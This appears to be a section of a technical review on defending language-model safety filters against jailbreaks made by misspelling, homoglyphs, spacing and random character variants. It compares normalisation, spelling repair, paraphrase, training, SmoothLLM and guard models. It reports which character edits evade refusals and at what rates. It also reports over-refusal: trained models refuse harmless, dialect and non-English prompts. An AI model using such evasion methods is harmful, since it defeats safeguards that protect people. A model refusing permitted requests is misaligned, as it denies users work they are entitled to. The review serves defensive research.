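Clean-up programs usually combine several steps. NFKC, one of the four Unicode forms that Moe and Roald describe, breaks characters into their parts, replaces full-width and decorative variants with ordinary letters, and rejoins the parts. Case folding makes capitals lowercase. Confusable mapping replaces one character with another from a list of lookalikes. The table shows the three steps applied in that order.

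| Text | After NFKC | After case folding | After confusable mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ｂｒｅａｄ (full-width letters) | bread | bread | bread |
| BrEaD | BrEaD | bread | bread |
| brеad (with a Cyrillic "е") | no change | no change | bread |
| br3ad | no change | no change | no change |
| braed | no change | no change | no change |
| сор (Russian for "litter") | no change | no change | cop |

None of the steps can repair "braed", because its letters are ordinary and only their order is wrong. In the last row, mapping every Cyrillic letter to a Latin one turns a correct Russian word into an English one. A safer rule replaces lookalikes only in words that mix alphabets. Case folding also loses information, for example by turning "US" into "us".

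The official list of lookalike characters is part of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a standard for detecting security problems. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the blogger paultendo puts the list at about 6,565 characters and quotes the standard's warning against using it to normalise identifiers such as usernames. The full list maps "m" to "rn", so "morning" would become "rnorning". The list also conflicts with NFKC on 31 characters. For example, the old long s (ſ) becomes "s" under NFKC but "f" in the list, so the result depends on which step runs first.

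Developers can avoid some of these problems by using a shorter list of characters to replace. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that first maps selected lookalikes to Latin letters, removes accents and deletes every invisible formatting character. This clean-up worked well when the trained detector was in use, but cleaning the training data too made the detector less robust, because it removed altered examples the detector could have learned from.

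#### A trial on Polish text

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a step that cleans up text before it reaches a small Polish safety classifier, which labels text in five categories, such as hate and crime. The step replaces Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes, rejoins spaced-out letters, shortens repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged.

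The researchers altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, and the share of labels that differed from those for the clean text. Macro F1 was 0.496 on clean text.

| Edit | F1 without clean-up | F1 with clean-up | Labels changed without clean-up | Labels changed with clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0% |
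| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Polish accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several edits combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The clean-up step recovered about three quarters of the average loss without retraining. It did not restore missing Polish accents, but their absence had little effect on the classifier.

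Górski and colleagues point out that they reversed edits they had made themselves, so the trial doesn't show how well the step works against someone who adapts to it. Three of the six edits had also appeared in the classifier's training. The test included no swapped letters, which the step can't repair. All 520 prompts were harmful, so the trial can't show whether cleaning up harmless messages causes false alarms.

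#### A trial on random variants

Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler normaliser, which applied NFKC and case folding and removed extra spaces. If it worked as a defence against repeated tries, many variants of a request would become identical after cleaning. They measured this with

collapse rate = 1 − (distinct variants after cleaning / distinct variants before cleaning)

The rate was 0%. All 100 random variants of each request were still distinct, because the normaliser removed differences in case but left the letters scrambled.

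On Llama 3.1 8B, cleaning the text left the share of requests for which at least one of 100 tries succeeded at 89%, and raised the success rate per try from 11.3% to 15.0%. Zhang and colleagues explain that random capitals and symbols had made the requests harder for the model to read, and that cleaning removed some of this difficulty.

Developers could avoid that side effect by giving the cleaned text to a filter and the original to the main model. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) recommends treating any transformed text as untrusted until the system has classified it again. It also makes sense for the filter to check the original, because a message that needed many letters replaced may deserve a closer look.

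### Spelling correction and paraphrase

Spell-checkers can repair visible errors that normalisation leaves alone. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested several kinds of repair on harmless questions. They altered a tenth of the words, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. Some questions came from BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and others from the maths set GSM8K. They reported how much of the lost accuracy each repair restored:

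recovery = (accuracy after repair − accuracy on altered text) / (accuracy on clean text − accuracy on altered text)

The table converts their results for Llama 3.1 8B back into correct answers out of 100.

| Condition | BoolQ, wrong letters | BoolQ, swapped letters | Maths, wrong letters | Maths, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 83 | 83 | 81 | 81 |
| Altered text, no repair | 73 | 73 | 65 | 67 |
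| Spell-checker | 76 | 72 | 67 | 63 |
| Prompt that warns of typos | 58 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| Model rewrites the text first | 13 | 11 | 73 | 67 |

The spell-checker slightly improved accuracy on text with wrong letters and slightly reduced it on text with swapped letters, where it often chose a real but incorrect word. These differences were only one to four questions, so they could be due to chance. Having the model rewrite the text had much larger effects. It restored half the lost accuracy on maths problems with wrong letters, but on BoolQ the model changed parts of the passage that the questions depended on. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, avoided this damage when rewriting, but its rewrites helped in only one of the four conditions.

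Zhu and colleagues also built a program that looked for damaged words and replaced them with likely ones from the vocabulary. It detected damaged words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.77 to 0.81, but restored the original word only 67–70% of the time and had a false-repair rate of 22–25%. It did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and task. A fluent but wrong word, or a changed number, can do more harm than a misspelling because it gives no sign of the error.

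Repair works better when the altered text still contains all the original information, as when Qwen3-30B removed invisible characters from maths problems. Filters may also work with less accurate repairs than reasoning tasks require, since they only have to recognize what a request is about. But a false repair could put a forbidden word into a harmless message. Zhu and colleagues tested reasoning rather than moderation, so their results don't show how often imperfect repairs would be good enough for a filter or how often they would introduce forbidden words.

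Paraphrasing rewrites the whole sentence, which usually removes the unusual spelling. Zhang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth, a defence that paraphrases each request five times, has the model answer every version, and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one of 100 random character variants succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Paraphrase and vote |
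|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 41 |

On Llama, the success rate per try fell by about two thirds, from 11.3% to 3.7%, but repeated tries made up for much of that reduction. In these tests, the judge inside the defence received the original, unedited request, an advantage it would not have in real use. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to produce five paraphrases and five answers for every request, including harmless ones.

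### Training on altered prompts

If a model's refusal data contain no misspelt requests, the obvious remedy is to add some. Li, Liu and Wu tried this on their five open models with two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a request x and a good answer y₊, in this case a refusal, and minimizes

L_SFT = −log π(y₊ | x)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. If every example is a refusal, a model can reduce this loss by learning to refuse everything.

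Direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, also uses a worse answer y₋, such as one that complies with the harmful request. It minimizes

L_DPO = −log σ(β [log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x))])

Here π₀ is the probability from the model before this training, β controls how close the new model stays to the old one, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more probable relative to the harmful answer.

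The researchers trained 55 versions of the models to compare 68 configurations. No DPO configuration closed the safety gap consistently across random seeds and sets of training examples. SFT on fragmented prompts closed the gap in three of the five model families, but those models also refused harmless prompts more often.

Li, Liu and Wu conclude that a repair needs the missing examples but that the examples alone are not enough. Their results support the second claim better than the first, because a method that uses no altered prompts might also work. They used LoRA, a low-compute technique that trains only a small set of added weights, so the results may not apply to developers who include altered prompts in a model's full refusal training.

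#### Distinguishing repair from blanket refusal

The attack success rate falls in the same way whether a model has learned to recognize misspelt harmful requests or to refuse misspelt text in general. Li, Liu and Wu therefore propose a paired test, Conv-Benign, to distinguish the two. A simple measure based on the same idea is

selective gain = increase in refusals of altered harmful requests − increase in refusals of comparable harmless requests

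Suppose training raises refusals of altered harmful requests from 50% to 95%. If refusals of similar harmless requests rise from 5% to 8%, the selective gain, which is the first increase minus the second, is 42 percentage points. If they rise from 5% to 50%, the selective gain is zero because refusals of both kinds of request rose by the same amount.

Safety training often makes models refuse harmless prompts too. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained two Llama 3 models on the harmful prompts the models refused least often. The attack success rate fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%, but the refusal rate for harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%.

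DPO can reduce this side effect in other settings. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts after SFT on safety examples in Hausa, a West African language. Adding DPO reduced this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. DPO taught the model more precisely when to refuse, after SFT had taught it how to phrase a refusal. Misspellings may be harder to learn than Hausa because a word can be altered in so many ways.

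Training on altered text has worked better for systems that only label messages, such as HiveTraceGuard-Pro, though false alarms remained a problem. David and colleagues found that training one probe on altered text was less effective than having it read the model's activations a few tokens later.

### Varied tokenization in training

Developers can also vary how the tokenizer splits the training text without changing the text itself. The model might receive "revolution" as one token in one example and as re + v + ol + ution in another. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* tested this by fine-tuning a Llama model with about one billion parameters on puzzles about the letters inside words.

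After training on text cut into pieces the usual way, the model solved 94.0% of the puzzles, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points when the test questions were cut at random. After training with enough variation in the cuts, it lost less than one point and did just as well on text with the usual cuts. The difference was larger when a program searched for cuts that would cause errors, with accuracy falling to 6.1% for the normally trained model and to 69.6% for one trained with varied cuts.

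Varying how text is split into tokens during training adds no computation when the finished model is in use. Varying the splits only in pre-training gave a small model mild protection, and also varying them in fine-tuning gave much more. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026), which used models that analyse text rather than generate it, also got its best results by varying the splits in both stages. When training data were scarce, varying them only in fine-tuning could be worse than not varying them at all.

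Neither study measured refusals. Varied cuts could help if they teach a model to refuse harmful words that are split into pieces, since this splitting seems to weaken refusals. But this kind of training uses only correctly spelt words, so the model would still not be trained on "braed" or on "bread" with a Cyrillic letter. A trial would have to apply varied cuts during refusal training and then test the model on misspelt requests, both harmful and harmless.

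### Adding random changes and taking a vote

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes how SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of every request, replaces randomly chosen characters in each, and has a judge decide whether the model's answer to each copy shows a successful jailbreak. The user receives an answer that matches the majority verdict. The defence works best against character strings that a program has optimized to defeat refusals, because these often stop working when a few characters change.

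If each copy defeats an attack independently with probability α, most of N copies do so with probability

P = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over all t greater than N/2

If each randomly changed copy of a prompt has a 70% chance of being refused (α = 0.7), the chance that a majority vote refuses the prompt is 84% with five copies and 92% with eleven. If each copy has only a 30% chance (α = 0.3), voting over five copies lowers the chance of refusal to 16%. Voting makes the more common outcome more likely, so it helps only if the random changes restore a refusal more than half the time.

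The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of one well-known optimized attack to nearly zero. Strings optimized against SmoothLLM itself did no better. A filter that blocks improbable text worked about as well against the same attack. Under SmoothLLM's original mathematical guarantee, changing a certain number of characters always stops an attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) later replaced this with a probabilistic guarantee, which still assumes that attackers don't know the random changes and don't adapt to them.

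These results are weak evidence about misspelt requests. Typos do not depend on an exact string as optimized attacks do, and the Best-of-N experiments showed that random character changes can themselves weaken refusals. Adding more random changes could therefore make a misspelt request either more or less likely to get a harmful answer.

The defence requires the model to generate at least one extra answer per request, and usually several. It may also make the answers worse. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, wrong letters in a tenth of the words lowered the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 90.8% to 81.5%. With reasoning mode on, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 75.8%. A defence that added similar errors to every request could reduce accuracy by a similar amount even for people who had spelt everything correctly.

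### Screening by a separate call

Zhang and colleagues placed a separate guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, in front of Llama 3.1 8B and repeated their test with 100 random character variants of each of 100 requests. The guard blocked about 97% of individual attempts, but at least one variant got past it for 53 of the requests. Sixteen of those requests led to a harmful answer, compared with 89 without the guard.

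The results depended heavily on the guard. When the researchers normalised the text first, 78 requests succeeded with a guard called WildGuard and 23 with Llama Guard 3. Normalisation didn't seem to help Llama Guard 3, since only 16 requests had succeeded without it. The counts of 23 and 16 may come from separate rounds of testing, but the difference would make sense if odd spelling makes a guard more likely to flag a request, as it seemed to do with Llama Guard 4 in the Russian tests.

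SAGE, a published defence that instructs the main model to assess a request before answering it, did even better on these character edits. Only 3 requests succeeded on Llama, and none succeeded on Qwen or Gemma. SAGE was much weaker against requests disguised as computer code, 67 of which succeeded on Llama.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate check with a fixed verdict. In a self-check, the model judges a request and answers it in the same response, so each retry produces a new verdict and a persistent user may eventually get the request through. This is a good reason to use a separate check against many kinds of disguise, but against character edits alone, the self-check did better in their figures. They did not measure how much delay or computation a separate check adds, or how many harmless requests either method would block. An exchange classifier like Anthropic's, which also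 reads the answer, can add protection.

### Costs for people who write differently

False alarms affect some people much more than others. If a filter flags 1% of correctly spelt harmless messages, someone who sends 20 of them a day has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm each day. If misspellings raised the rate as much as the alterations in the Russian tests did, someone who misspells a word in every message would have a 41% chance.

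People with dyslexia are likely to be in this position, since many of them make frequent phonetic spelling errors. Most of the trials above used computer-generated errors, so they don't measure how much the countermeasures would disadvantage people with dyslexia. Le and colleagues noted that spell-checkers have trouble with phonetic spellings, so these tools may help people with dyslexia less than other users.

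Second-language writers may get worse answers even without a filter. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises an earlier study of three models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. When given a short biography of a user with limited English, the models were less accurate, withheld information more often and were more likely to be condescending. The models are now old, and the study used stated biographies rather than real language errors.

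#### Dialect

Some people use non-standard spelling on purpose to represent a dialect, and automated moderation has often treated dialect writing as offensive. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), classifiers from a 2019 study were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The training labels contributed to this, because people were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its probable dialect.

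*How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model had a higher false-alarm rate for African American English than for standard American English at every threshold except the extremes.

Chat models can also refuse harmless requests. Haq and Saldías gave two open models harmless but sensitive prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. Writing the instructions in African American English or Singapore English reduced refusals to nearly zero, while stating that the user was Black increased them. The answers to dialect prompts were also more negative, especially on politics and religion. The instructions followed a template and differed in grammar and vocabulary as well as spelling, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of spelling. Still, if developers tried to fix weak refusals by making models treat unusual spelling as a warning sign, the models could refuse many harmless requests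 from people who write in dialect.

#### Several languages and scripts

Normalisation steps that are harmless in English can damage text in other languages, such as Persian, French and Russian. People who mix scripts in one message are especially likely to be affected, because a rule that looks for mixed alphabets may mistake their normal writing for disguised text.

Refusal rates for harmless requests already vary widely between languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that an older Mistral 7B model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, while Qwen and Llama models refused about 22–33% in most of the South Asian languages the study covered. GPT-4o and Grok 3 had the lowest rates. Training on altered prompts could add to these differences if it made a model refuse more unfamiliar text. Developers should therefore test any countermeasure on harmless text in every language and script their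 users write in.

### Countermeasures by family

The table matches each family of edits with the measure that addresses it most directly. Screening by a separate guard and training on altered text apply to every family, but how well they work depends on the guard and the training data.

| Family | Most direct countermeasure | Evidence | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter order | Spelling correction; paraphrase | Spell-checking did not help in the tests by Zhu and colleagues; paraphrase helped moderately against random variants | Real but wrong words; extra computing |
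| Letter errors | Spelling correction | Small gains on harmless questions | False repairs; altered numbers stay wrong |
| Digits and symbols for letters | Turning them back into letters | Recovered most of the loss in the Polish trial | Can damage codes, names and numbers |
| Accents | Removing accents | Worked well for an older English toxicity classifier | Merges different words in French and other languages |
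| Homoglyphs | Confusable mapping in words that mix alphabets | Reversed every changed label in the Polish trial | Can damage text in other scripts |
| Split Chinese characters | Rejoining the parts | Not part of these trials | Standard normalisation has no rule for it |
| Respelling by sound | Matching by sound; training on altered text | Aswal and Jaiswal report that it evaded standard defences; training the later layers of one model helped | Can affect dialect spelling |
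| Spacing and punctuation | Closing up split words | Recovered most of the loss from added spaces in the Polish trial | Can join separate words |
| Casing | Case folding | Removes the difference completely, but did not stop variants that also contained other edits | Loses distinctions such as "US" and "us" |
| Invisible characters | Deleting them, with exceptions by language | Restores the original string if the exceptions are right | Can break Persian and other spelling |
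| Heavy scrambling (borderline) | Paraphrase; screening by a guard | Both reduced success with random variants that included scrambled words | Neither stopped all repeated tries |
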